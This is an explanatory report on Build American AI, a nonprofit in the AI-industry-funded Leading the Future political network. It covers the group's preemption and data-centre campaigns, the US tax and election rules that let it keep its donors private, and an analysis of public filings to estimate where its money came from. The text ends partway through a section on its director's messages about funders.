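# Build American AI: the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network that need not name its donors

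## What is Build American AI, and how does it fit into Leading the Future?

Build American AI is a US nonprofit that campaigns on artificial intelligence policy. It is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that launched in August 2025 with money from AI investors and executives. The network works to elect politicians friendly to the industry and defeat those who want stricter rules. Its leaders announced the nonprofit in October 2025. Build American AI has campaigned mainly for preemption, meaning federal law that would override the AI laws passed by states such as California and New York. Since August 2026 it has also campaigned for building data centres, the large computing sites on which AI systems run.

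The network does its election work through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Build American AI is instead a tax-exempt "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code. Such a group may lobby without limit and do some election work, and it need not name its donors to the public. Reporters often call such groups "dark money", as Axios did in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, which broke the news of the launch.

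The two kinds of group also tend to buy different kinds of advertising. Super PACs mostly pay for express advocacy, which calls for the election or defeat of an identified candidate. The law treats this spending as an independent expenditure if the spender does not coordinate with a candidate or party. An issue ad argues for a policy without calling for anyone's election or defeat. According to Axios, Build American AI planned to focus on issue ads aimed at both Congress and the states, and to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring of 2026.

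### The parts of the network

The network's lead committee, Leading the Future PAC, dates from 15 August 2025, according to the *Leading the Future* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The network now includes four other groups. The spending figures below cover independent expenditures in the 2026 election cycle and come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker.

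| Group | Legal form | Part in the network | Independent expenditures | Must report donors to the FEC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future PAC | Super PAC | Lead committee; raises most of the money and passes it on | None listed | Yes |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Works in Republican contests | $16.3 million | Yes |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Works in Democratic contests | $18.7 million | Yes |
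| Building the Future | Super PAC | Supports candidates who favour data centres | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Issue ads, sign-up drives, public campaigns | None listed | No |

Splitting the work by party lets the network support friendly candidates on both sides. Think Big, its Democratic arm, has also spent by far its largest sum, $8.2 million, opposing Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced AI models. Bores lost the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that the network also funded a PAC supporting the Republican Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

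Build American AI announced Building the Future on 31 August 2026, a year after the network's other groups were formed. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* described it as a super PAC that would support and oppose state and federal candidates, though the nonprofit said it was focusing on issues rather than particular races for the moment. By mid-October the super PAC was running ads. It and American Mission together spent $5.2 million, by Citation Needed's count, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, who lost.

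Two political operatives, one from each party, lead the network. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* push against AI laws. The nonprofit has its own executive director, Nathan Leamer, who once advised Ajit Pai, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission. Leamer was also a vice president of Targeted Victory, and the nonprofit's president, Jill Barclay, was a managing director there, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*.

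Leamer appears to have little independence from Moffatt and Vlasto. In a text message published in Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, he wrote that they "run LTF which funds my crew BAAI." A spokesman for the network told the same outlet that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make all decisions on candidates, policy and operations. Build American AI therefore looks more like a department of the same organisation as the super PACs, with a different tax status, than an independent ally.

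### The Fairshake model and Chris Lehane's advice

The founders had a model to copy in Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry that spent heavily in the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes its method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want regulation the industry dislikes, and giving to friends or possible friends in both parties. Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of cryptocurrency. He lost in 2024, and Fairshake claimed credit. Such a defeat is valuable to the industry largely because other legislators may then decide that voting against it is not worth the risk.

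A less visible part of the method, which White (2026) calls "back the winners" in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, was to put fairly small sums into many races that Fairshake's candidates were going to win anyway. This rewarded loyalty and raised Fairshake's success rate. In 2026 a spokesman reported winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 contests in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. White also found that about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Brown won back a Senate seat despite $64 million of the industry's money. Leading the Future seems to have adopted this practice too. It spent about $10 million in the 2026 general election, mostly on safe seats, according to WIRED reporting that Stan (2026) cites in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

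Build American AI's forerunner is Stand With Crypto, a 501(c)(4) that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. It gave candidates letter grades on their crypto policy, set up local chapters whose members wrote to and phoned their representatives, and took supporters to the Capitol. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* argues that the group's value lay largely in appearance, because lobbyists could point to ordinary "crypto voters" instead of only a few rich executives. Build American AI has sent candidates a questionnaire on AI policy and gathered a list of more than 500,000 supporters, mainly through paid advertising. An important difference for disclosure is that Stand With Crypto had no formal connection to Fairshake, whereas Build American AI belongs openly to the network whose super PACs spend on elections.

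Several people link the crypto and AI efforts. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and its founders are among Leading the Future's largest. Chris Lehane, a former lawyer in the Clinton White House, now heads global affairs at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Transformer notes that he often gets the credit for designing the crypto industry's political strategy.

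Transformer reported that Lehane was one of several people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its partisan super PACs and Build American AI. OpenAI's spokeswoman partly confirmed this, saying that the founders consulted Lehane while setting up the PAC and that he has no current involvement. Lehane told WIRED that he had advised OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on political giving only "in a very general way". Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto as co-leader. That claim has weaker support because it rests on unnamed people and on neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denying it when asked. Advice at the founding does not establish control afterwards, and OpenAI says that neither the company nor Brockman and his wife Anna have given to Build American AI or taken part in it.

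### The campaign for preemption

When Build American AI began work, Congress had already refused once to stop states from regulating AI. The House version of a 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, contained a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and a later attempt to pass a similar ban through the annual defence bill also failed, as Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) recounts.

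On 24 November 2025 the network launched a $10 million campaign to press Congress for a national AI policy that would override state laws. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025) quoted Leamer's claim of "broad public demand" for it. The ads were to run on television, online and on social media. Vlasto argued that a patchwork of state rules, written by people without technical expertise, would slow the United States in its race with China.

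According to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, Leamer confirmed that Build American AI supported preempting state AI laws even without new federal consumer protections specific to AI, pointing to existing laws, such as those against fraud. So in late 2025, the "national standard" in the group's advertising could have meant little more than the absence of state rules. In December, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a federal framework that would preempt state AI laws, and Build American AI applauded it.

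In August 2026 the group ran an ad with the line "When AI rules vary from state to state, innovation grinds to a halt", which Ecarma (2026) quotes in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*. Many of its ads asked people to sign a letter to Congress demanding a "comprehensive national AI plan", with investment in the power grid and chipmaking and "a unified approach" to adopting the technology. This is issue advertising, because it asks people to sign a letter about legislation and neither the line nor the letter, as quoted, names a candidate, mentions an election or asks anyone to vote. If the same ad had ended with a call to vote against Alex Bores for having written a state AI law, it would have been express advocacy, the kind of spending that Think Big reported to the FEC when it opposed Bores.

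An issue ad may name a politician. In another ad, the group asked viewers to "support President Trump's call for a national standard". It was seeking support for a policy, and Trump was not on the ballot in 2026.

### Illinois, New York and a partial change of position

In 2026 the group endorsed a state AI bill, Illinois's SB 315, which was surprising given its first campaign. The bill applies to the most capable models of companies with at least $500 million in revenue. It requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of such models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois House passed it 110 to 0. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027.

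Build American AI endorsed the bill after it had passed and shortly after OpenAI had endorsed it. Around the same time, Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions of dollars against one of its authors. Transformer observes that both moves followed OpenAI's change of policy. OpenAI had begun to present the Illinois, New York and California laws as possible models for federal law, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Andreessen Horowitz had long argued against regulating AI state by state, and another group it supports opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act.

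The sequence is consistent with OpenAI's preferences influencing the network, but does not prove it. The unanimous vote in the Illinois House would have made opposition look futile to any lobbyist, and a group gives up very little by endorsing a bill that has already passed.

The group also continued to support preemption. Its ad about rules that vary from state to state ran in August, after the endorsement of SB 315. In a CNBC interview reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Vlasto denied that Leading the Future was against state laws and cited its support for the RAISE Act, but he still called for a "broad, national, consistent framework". These positions are compatible if the aim is one federal law that borrows from the milder state laws and displaces the rest. On this reading, the network changed what it would accept in a national standard but still wanted only one standard.

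### Data centres, and the months around the midterms

On 31 August 2026, Build American AI announced a campaign about data centres. Moore (2026) reported in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* that polls suggested three-quarters of Americans would oppose one near them. One of the nonprofit's social media posts read, "Data centers are not evil." The group said it had about $50 million and would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, with advertising, research, press work and the organising of local supporters. It cited Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models, and praised the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, for making companies pay for the power and infrastructure they use.

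These issue ads ran in states where data centres had become part of election campaigns. Candidates for governor were arguing over data centres in Kansas and Wisconsin, and in Ohio the subject had entered the Senate race between Sherrod Brown and the Republican Jon Husted. An ad in favour of data centres could have helped one candidate in such a race without naming anyone, though the cause was so unpopular that it may not have.

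The elections of 3 November went badly for that cause. Stan reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Democrats won control of Congress. In *Democrats win Congress*, Rijo (2026) expects the result to upend Republican plans to preempt state AI laws. A Democratic Congress could still write a national standard that overrides some state rules, but a ban on state regulation without such a standard, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 under Republican control, now looks very unlikely.

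Build American AI appears to have announced no new campaign between the vote and early December 2026. In August, it was planning to extend the data centre campaign to more states as legislators drafted bills for their 2027 sessions, many of which open in January.

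## Why does it not have to name its donors?

Build American AI does not have to name its donors because federal tax law lets a 501(c)(4) keep their names private, and election law requires disclosure only for certain kinds of political spending, which do not include ads about preemption. If the group bought ads calling for a candidate's defeat, it would have to name some donors, though perhaps not many. It could give money to a super PAC without naming any.

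### The primary-purpose test

The tax code requires a 501(c)(4) to operate "exclusively for the promotion of social welfare". In its regulation, the Treasury interprets "exclusively" as "primarily". Work for or against a candidate does not count as social welfare, but a group may do some of it if it is not the group's primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025).

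Neither the statute nor the regulation sets a percentage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia contrasted this with the clearer rules for charities under section 501(c)(3), which may do no campaigning, and political organisations under section 527, which must be primarily political. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) training materials released in 2014 suggested a 51 percent threshold for social welfare work, according to Bond Case Briefs' *EO training materials suggest 51 percent threshold for social welfare activity* (2014). Under that threshold, a group could put almost half of its effort into elections. But the figure does not bind the IRS, and the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* points out that it is unclear how to measure campaign activity. In 2013 the IRS proposed a firmer definition of "candidate-related political activity", which the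 Journal of Accountancy described at the time, but the IRS never adopted it.

So the IRS weighs the facts of each case. Its main guide for ads that mix policy with politics is Revenue Ruling 2004-6, which the IRS still listed on its website in July 2026. An ad looks more like election work if it names a candidate, runs close to an election, targets that candidate's voters, or concerns an issue that divides the candidates. It looks more like lobbying if it names a specific bill and runs shortly before a vote on it. If Build American AI ran an ad asking people to phone a senator the week before the Senate voted on preemption, that would probably be lobbying. The same ad could well count as election work if it ran in late October, with no vote expected and the senator in a close race against an opponent who disagreed on AI policy.

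The IRS can deny or revoke the tax status of a group that fails the test. Holland & Knight (2014) described a group that the IRS turned down because its primary activity was taking part in a political campaign.

Unlike election work, lobbying can count as promoting social welfare if it is germane to the group's purpose. According to IRS wording in a Port of Los Angeles file, such lobbying may even be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity. Build American AI exists to promote a national AI policy, and preemption is germane to that, so its spending on preemption ads helps it pass the test. In principle, every dollar of that spending also allows it to do some election work.

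It would be hard for a critic to argue successfully that the group mainly serves AI investors and not the community, since almost any lobby can describe its cause as good for the public. Even a successful argument might not reveal much, because the group's backers could form a trade association under section 501(c)(6), which need not give its donors' names to the public or the IRS.

### What Form 990 shows

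Most of what the public can learn from tax records comes from Form 990, the yearly return, which anyone may ask the group to provide. It covers the group's income, spending, assets, officers and their pay, largest contractors, and the organisations that receive substantial grants from it. The form is therefore much more useful for finding out where money went than where it came from.

Schedule B, an attachment to the tax return, covers contributors who give $5,000 or more in a year. The public version omits their names. Federal law forbids the IRS from publishing contributors' names for any tax-exempt group other than a private foundation or a section 527 political organisation. The amounts are public unless they would identify the donor. Build American AI's return might therefore show that one contributor gave $10 million, but not who it was.

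Until 2018, 501(c)(4)s had to give their donors' names to the IRS in confidence. The agency dropped that requirement in July 2018, but a federal court in Montana set the change aside a year later because the IRS had not first asked for public comment. The Treasury then asked for comments, received 8,387, and made the change final in May 2020. Under the IRS's *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020), a 501(c)(4) must still report the amount of each large contribution and keep the donors' names in its records. The IRS can demand the names if it examines the group.

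The rule therefore gave the IRS less information but did not change what the public could see. The IRS argued that it did not need the names every year to administer tax law, and that holding them created a risk of leaks. Opponents replied that the names could help expose illegal foreign money in elections. The IRS answered that Congress had not authorised it to enforce campaign finance law, and that it generally could not pass the names to the agencies that do.

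The IRS will seldom see the donors' names because it rarely examines nonprofits' returns. Young America's Foundation (2026), a conservative student organisation, cites IRS data showing only 889 examinations of Form 990-family returns in the latest year.

That figure comes from a lawsuit over donor lists, which the organisation filed on 13 July 2026 with the National Taxpayers Union Foundation (NTUF) representing it. The suit challenges only section 6033(b)(5) of the tax code, which requires 501(c)(3) groups to give the IRS their large donors' names, although NTUF's *Young America's Foundation v. Internal Revenue Service* presents the case as an attempt to end the collection of Schedule B. Build American AI is not a 501(c)(3) and already sends no names, so a victory would not change its duties. It could still matter indirectly, because a ruling that the First Amendment prevents the IRS from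 collecting donor lists would make it harder for a later administration to restore the old requirement for 501(c)(4)s. The Buckeye Institute has brought a similar challenge, which the government took to the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in 2025.

The 2020 rule was still in force when Young America's Foundation sued, and the foundation's complaint quotes the current text. The IRS plans to revise Form 990. TaxProf Blog's *Updates on efforts to improve nonprofit transparency* (2026) lists changes concerning government grants, government contracts and fiscal sponsorship (in which one nonprofit handles money for another project), but none concerning donors' names.

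### When the first return is due

A tax-exempt group must file Form 990 by the fifteenth day of the fifth month after its tax year ends, but can get six more months by asking. For a group that began in August 2025 and uses the calendar year, the first return covers only the last months of 2025 and was due on 15 May 2026, or on 16 November 2026 with the extension.

A new group can also choose a tax year that ends in another month, as long as its first tax year lasts no more than twelve months. If the group's first tax year ended on 31 July 2026, its return would be due on 15 December 2026, or 15 June 2027 with an extension.

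These dates make the form of little use to voters. A group that reports by calendar year can wait until 15 November 2027 to file its return for 2026, more than a year after the midterm elections.

### What a nonprofit must tell the FEC

A nonprofit's disclosure duties under election law depend on what it buys. It does not have to report an ad to the FEC if the ad argues for preemption and names no candidate.

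A nonprofit that spends more than $250 a year on independent expenditures must report each payment, its date and recipient, and the candidate it supports or opposes. It must also name certain donors who gave more than $200. Until 2018, an FEC rule meant that almost no donors fell into that group. The courts struck down the rule in a case about Crossroads GPS, a 501(c)(4) that opposed Democrats.

At a Crossroads fundraiser in Tampa in 2012, the Republican strategist Karl Rove told guests about a donor who would give $3 million to help elect Josh Mandel, a Senate candidate in Ohio. The donor wanted others to match the gift, and the appeal raised $1.3 million. Crossroads named none of these donors. The FEC's 1980 rule required a group to name only those who gave to further "the reported independent expenditure", meaning a particular ad. The FEC's lawyers concluded that the Mandel supporter had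 not paid for a particular ad, and the commissioners split three to three. By then, this reading had already helped donors stay anonymous. Crossroads made over $100 million of independent expenditures after its creation in 2010 and disclosed no contributions in its reports to the FEC.

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, challenged the rule and won. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (2020), the D.C. Circuit found that the rule conflicted with the statute in two ways. The statute covers donors who give to further "an" independent expenditure, meaning any of the group's. It separately covers everyone whose gifts count as "contributions", meaning money given to influence a federal election. The FEC's *Commission adopts interim final rule on independent expenditure reporting* (2022) records the removal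 of the old rule, and the statute now applies directly.

The decision does not force a nonprofit to name all its donors. In its guidance after the first ruling, the FEC (2018) limited the disclosure requirement to donors whose gifts were "earmarked for political purposes" and intended to influence elections. Build American AI would apparently not have to name someone who gave to support its lobbying. The court declined to define precisely which gifts require disclosure, and the Congressional Research Service (2018) found that campaign professionals disagreed about which ones do.

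Groups can also use timing to avoid disclosure. A memo by the law firm TRSG (2020) concluded that a group has to name only donors who gave in the same quarter as the independent expenditure. On that reading, a gift on 30 September would not appear in the report on an October ad. The urgent reports that groups file within a day or two of large independent expenditures need not name donors. For an October ad, the names are due in a quarterly report on 31 January, almost three months after the election.

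A separate rule covers "electioneering communications", which are ads that name a candidate without calling for a vote. An ad counts only if it runs on broadcast, cable or satellite within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary and, for congressional races, can reach at least 50,000 people in the district or state, according to vLex's *Electioneering Communications*. A group that spends more than $10,000 a year on such ads must report them by the end of the next day. Ads that run only on social media do not count, and neither did Build American AI's ad about Trump, because he was not a candidate.

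When the group runs electioneering communications, it must name only donors who gave $1,000 or more "for the purpose of furthering" them. The D.C. Circuit upheld that limit in *Van Hollen v. FEC* in 2016, according to the FEC's summary. The court relied partly on *Chevron*, a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. The Supreme Court left earlier decisions based on *Chevron* in place, so the limit still applies, though a challenge in another circuit might now have a better chance. The CREW decision looks more secure because it relies on the plain words of the statute.

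### When a nonprofit becomes a political committee

A nonprofit that became a political committee would have to name everyone who gave it more than $200 in a year. The statute sets the threshold at only $1,000 in contributions or expenditures. The Supreme Court narrowed the definition in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), so that a group not under a candidate's control qualifies only if its "major purpose" is to elect or defeat candidates.

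The FEC applies this test case by case and looks at the group's own activity. Close ties to a super PAC do not by themselves make a group a political committee. Build American AI has the same leaders as the network's super PACs, but Citation Needed lists no independent expenditures by it, and most of its known campaigns concern legislation or data centres. On those facts, it probably is not a political committee. The argument that it is one would be stronger if most of its money went to super PACs.

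The FEC needs four commissioners to approve enforcement, and it has had fewer than four for as long as Build American AI has existed. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reported that only two remained in early December and that more than 300 cases were waiting. A nonprofit that left out a donor in 2026 therefore ran little immediate risk, although the FEC can seek civil penalties for five years. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, noted that the agency still publishes campaign finance reports. The Senate was preparing to vote on two Republican nominees who would restore the quorum. One of them, Andrew Woodson, appears to be the Andrew G. Woodson whose name is on Crossroads' brief in the CREW case.

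### Giving through a super PAC

A super PAC must name its contributors, but when a nonprofit gives it money, it lists the nonprofit as the contributor, along with the amount. It has no general duty to find out who gave the money to the nonprofit. The D.C. Circuit described such a nonprofit as "a kind of pass-through, non-disclosure vehicle".

The CREW decision only partly closed this gap, because a nonprofit's duty to name donors begins when it makes independent expenditures itself. Soon after the first ruling, the Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* pointed out that a nonprofit could give to a super PAC instead. A nonprofit that does so files no donor report with the FEC. The law also bans making a contribution in someone else's name, so if a donor used Build American AI merely to deliver money to a super PAC, the FEC could treat that donor as the real contributor. It would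 need evidence of the arrangement and the votes of four commissioners.

### One gift, four uses

Suppose someone gives Build American AI $1 million on 1 October 2026, and the group spends it on 13 October, three weeks before the midterms. The senator in the example is running for re-election, and the group does no other election spending that quarter. What the public learns depends on how the group spends the money and why the donor gave it.

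| Use of the $1 million | What the public learns about the spending | If the donor gave for general support | If the donor gave to influence the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad for preemption that names no candidate | Nothing from the FEC; only yearly totals on Form 990 | No name | No name |
| Television ad that names the senator but does not call for a vote | Cost, payee and senator's name, by the end of the next day | No name | A name only if the gift was for ads of this kind |
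| Ad saying "vote against" the senator | Cost, payee and senator's name, within about two days | Probably no name | The donor's name, by 31 January 2027 |
| Transfer to a super PAC | Build American AI's name, the date and the amount, in the super PAC's next report | No name | No name |

In all four cases, Schedule B should later show a $1 million contribution without the donor's name. Only the third use is likely to expose a donor who wanted to influence the election. Even then, disclosure depends largely on evidence of the donor's purpose, which outsiders rarely have. A donor who wants privacy can give for general support instead.

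### Broadcast, lobbying and state rules

Television and radio stations must keep public files on ads about national legislative issues. These files list the buyer, its officers or directors, and the price and schedule of the airtime. They would help a researcher trace Build American AI's advertising, but they do not cover its donors.

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act covers direct contact with members of Congress and other officials, but not ads that ask the public to write to Congress. A group that employs lobbyists must name any other organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and takes an active part in planning or supervising it. Build American AI's filings might therefore name a company that helped to run its lobbying, but they would not name an individual donor.

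States can require more disclosure, and New York does. Under its lobbying law, an organisation that spends more than $15,000 a year, and at least 3 percent of its total spending, on lobbying in the state must name anyone who gave more than $2,500 towards that lobbying. The law also covers ads that urge the public to contact state legislators about a bill. If Build American AI had spent enough on such ads about the RAISE Act, it might have had to name the donors who paid for them. Its ads aimed at Congress would not count.

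## Who pays for it, as far as public records show?

Public records identify the donors of about $76 million to the network's super PACs. Nearly all of it came from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The same records contain only one known payment to Build American AI, a $500,000 gift from Leading the Future PAC. The nonprofit said in August 2026 that it had about $50 million in cash. Most of that could not have come from the super PACs, so it probably came from donors who gave directly to the nonprofit and whose names are not public.

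### The one recorded gift

Leading the Future PAC paid Build American AI $500,000 on 9 October 2025, before the nonprofit launched publicly later that month. The committee reported the payment as a "donation" in its first FEC filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers 15 August to 31 December 2025.

NOTUS (2026) reported that the committee gave $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and Build American AI. The figure for Build American AI seems to be a mistake, because the committee's payments for the period totaled only $11.04 million. That total was made up of $10 million for the two super PACs, about $540,000 in running costs and the $500,000 donation to the nonprofit.

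### The super PACs' donors

The committee reported $50.3 million in receipts in the same filing, with $50.1 million from donations and the rest from bank interest. It took in another $25 million in February 2026. Two smaller donors gave to the partisan super PACs instead.

| Donor | Amount | Committee that received it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | $50 million | Leading the Future PAC | $25 million in August 2025, $25 million in February 2026 |
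| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future PAC | September 2025 |
| Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | $500,000 | Think Big | October 2025 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, a company linked to the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | $250,000 | American Mission | Second half of 2025 |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | Leading the Future PAC | August 2025 |

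These gifts add up to $75.85 million. Andreessen Horowitz gave about two-thirds of it and the Brockmans almost all the rest.

The 2025 filing lists a $25 million gift from a16z Capital Management, Andreessen Horowitz's legal entity, and $12.5 million each from the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The founders' entries carry the note "partnership attribution", which means they divide the firm's gift between its owners and are not additional money. The committee's own total of $50.1 million is correct only if the $25 million is counted once.

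The campaign finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center appears to have made this mistake. Its *Complaint* (2026), which concerns the super PACs' payments to vendors, lists $25 million from each founder and another $50 million from their firm. With the Brockmans and Perplexity, the total comes to $125.1 million, which is $50 million too high. Apparently by coincidence, this total nearly matches the $125 million that the network said it had raised by the end of 2025, so a reader could easily take the list as confirmation of the network's claim.

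Transfers inside the network cause a smaller error. Citation Needed gives a combined total of $80.8 million, but this includes $5 million that Leading the Future PAC passed to Think Big. Without that transfer, its total matches the table. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts political giving by AI companies and their leaders at over $180 million. That figure does not show what this network received, because it includes money from Anthropic, which funds the network's main rival.

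Leading the Future said the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. It told the New York Times in February that the second gift would arrive by the end of March, but the money never came. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had caused. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the change to pressure from staff.

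Other donors also seem to have lost enthusiasm. Hashim and Irwin (2026) note in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future PAC reported no new donations for July to September 2026. They also report that Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said Conway regretted giving to the operation at all.

### The network's own totals

In January 2026, the network said that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its super PACs' filings for that period show about $51 million from outside donors, a gap of about $74 million.

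Promised money probably explains much of the gap. In April the network raised its total to "more than $140 million", according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. But Leading the Future PAC had received $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz in the meantime. If the January figure covered only money already received, the April figure should have been about $150 million. So the network probably counted at least some of that $25 million before it arrived. It may well have counted the Brockmans' second $25 million too. Together, the two gifts would explain $50 million of the gap, leaving about $24 million.

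The network's claim about cash is more informative because it excludes money that was only promised. The network said it had $70 million on hand at the start of 2026. By NOTUS's figures, Leading the Future PAC then had $39.3 million, Think Big almost $5.4 million and American Mission about $5 million, for a total of roughly $50 million. If the network's statement was accurate, affiliates that do not report to the FEC held about $20 million. Build American AI is the obvious candidate, and $20 million is close to the $24 million left over from the first comparison. This is only an inference from rounded press statements, but it suggests that the nonprofit had large donors of its own within a few months of its launch.

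The same reasoning applies to April. If the $140 million included the Brockmans' second gift, the network had actually raised about $115 million, of which the super PACs had reported $76 million. That would leave about $39 million for the nonprofit and any other affiliates. Build American AI claimed more than this in August, after launching a $10 million advertising campaign. So either it received further large gifts in the spring and summer, or at least one of the announced totals is unreliable.

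The group said its listed supporters were not donating, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters*. Small donors therefore do not explain the money.

### Could the super PACs have supplied the $50 million?

Leamer's remark that Leading the Future "funds my crew" could mean that the nonprofit's money came from the super PACs. If so, the public would already know the original donors. The filings can be used to check this, because if the super PACs had sent the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars, that amount should be missing from their accounts.

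The calculation starts with about $76 million from outside the network. It excludes transfers between the super PACs because they only move the same money around, and counting them as income or spending would make the result wrong. By mid-October 2026, Think Big had received $24.5 million from Leading the Future PAC, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), and American Mission had received at least $20 million.

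Sledge's analysis for The Intercept found that the network had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The analysis appeared on 29 October, when the latest regular reports available ran to 14 October. The available totals for independent expenditures are for other dates. The network had spent just over $28 million by early September, according to Moore, and $37.6 million by the end of the campaign, by Citation Needed's count. Its spending as of the date of the cash balance must lie between those two figures.

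| | With spending to early September | With spending to the end of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Money from outside donors | $76 million | $76 million |
| Less independent expenditures | $28 million | $37.6 million |
| Less cash reported in October | $34 million | $34 million |
| Left over | $14 million | $4.4 million |

The first column leaves out some spending from September and October, so its result is too high. The second column subtracts some money twice, because the super PACs paid for their last ads out of the $34 million. The true remainder is therefore between $4.4 million and $14 million.

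Known payments account for about $4.4 million of it. Leading the Future PAC gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee whose spending does not appear in the federal totals. It also spent about $900,000 on running costs up to March 2026 and gave the nonprofit its $500,000. That leaves at most about $10 million unexplained. Some of this probably went on Think Big's other costs, since that committee had paid out $23.1 million by mid-October but reported only $18.8 million in independent expenditures even by December. Even if the whole $10 million went to Build American AI, it would be only a fifth of the cash that the nonprofit said it had.

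This result still holds, though less strongly, with a lower estimate of the super PACs' cash. Hashim and Irwin put the cash at "over $20m" in mid-October and spending at $28.4 million. With those figures, the super PACs could have given the nonprofit up to about $24 million, which is still less than half of $50 million.

The committee's payments, taken quarter by quarter, point the same way:

- **January to March 2026.** Leading the Future's *Itemized Receipts* (2026), which also lists payments, contains none to Build American AI. The listed payments explain the whole change in the committee's balance.
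- **April to June.** The balance fell from $51.1 million to $31.5 million while the committee gave $20 million to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A large gift to the nonprofit would have needed new income to cover it, and Citation Needed lists no donation to the committee after February.
- **July and August.** The committee began July with $31.5 million and received no new donations. Even if it had emptied its account, it could not have produced $50 million, and the network still had plenty of cash in October.

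The $50 million figure is less certain than the filings because it comes from the nonprofit, which gave it to Axios for the launch of its data centre campaign. A group that wants to impress legislators has a reason to quote a large number. If the true figure was much smaller, the super PACs could have provided a larger share. If $50 million is roughly right, at least half of the money, and probably much more, reached the nonprofit by a route that the FEC's records do not cover.

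Those records do not show who gave it. Andreessen Horowitz is a reasonable guess, because it is the network's largest donor and the only one known to have given the network a large sum in 2026. But no public record shows the firm giving directly to Build American AI, and the money could equally have come from a donor who has never appeared in the super PACs' filings.

### Leamer's messages and the denials

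The best-known evidence about the nonprofit's donors comes from its executive director, Nathan Leamer. On 3 May 2026, he told Transformer by text message that he was "funded by four separate entities" for the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When asked later how he, Moffatt, Vlasto and OpenAI's Chris Lehane divided the work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but that they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto.

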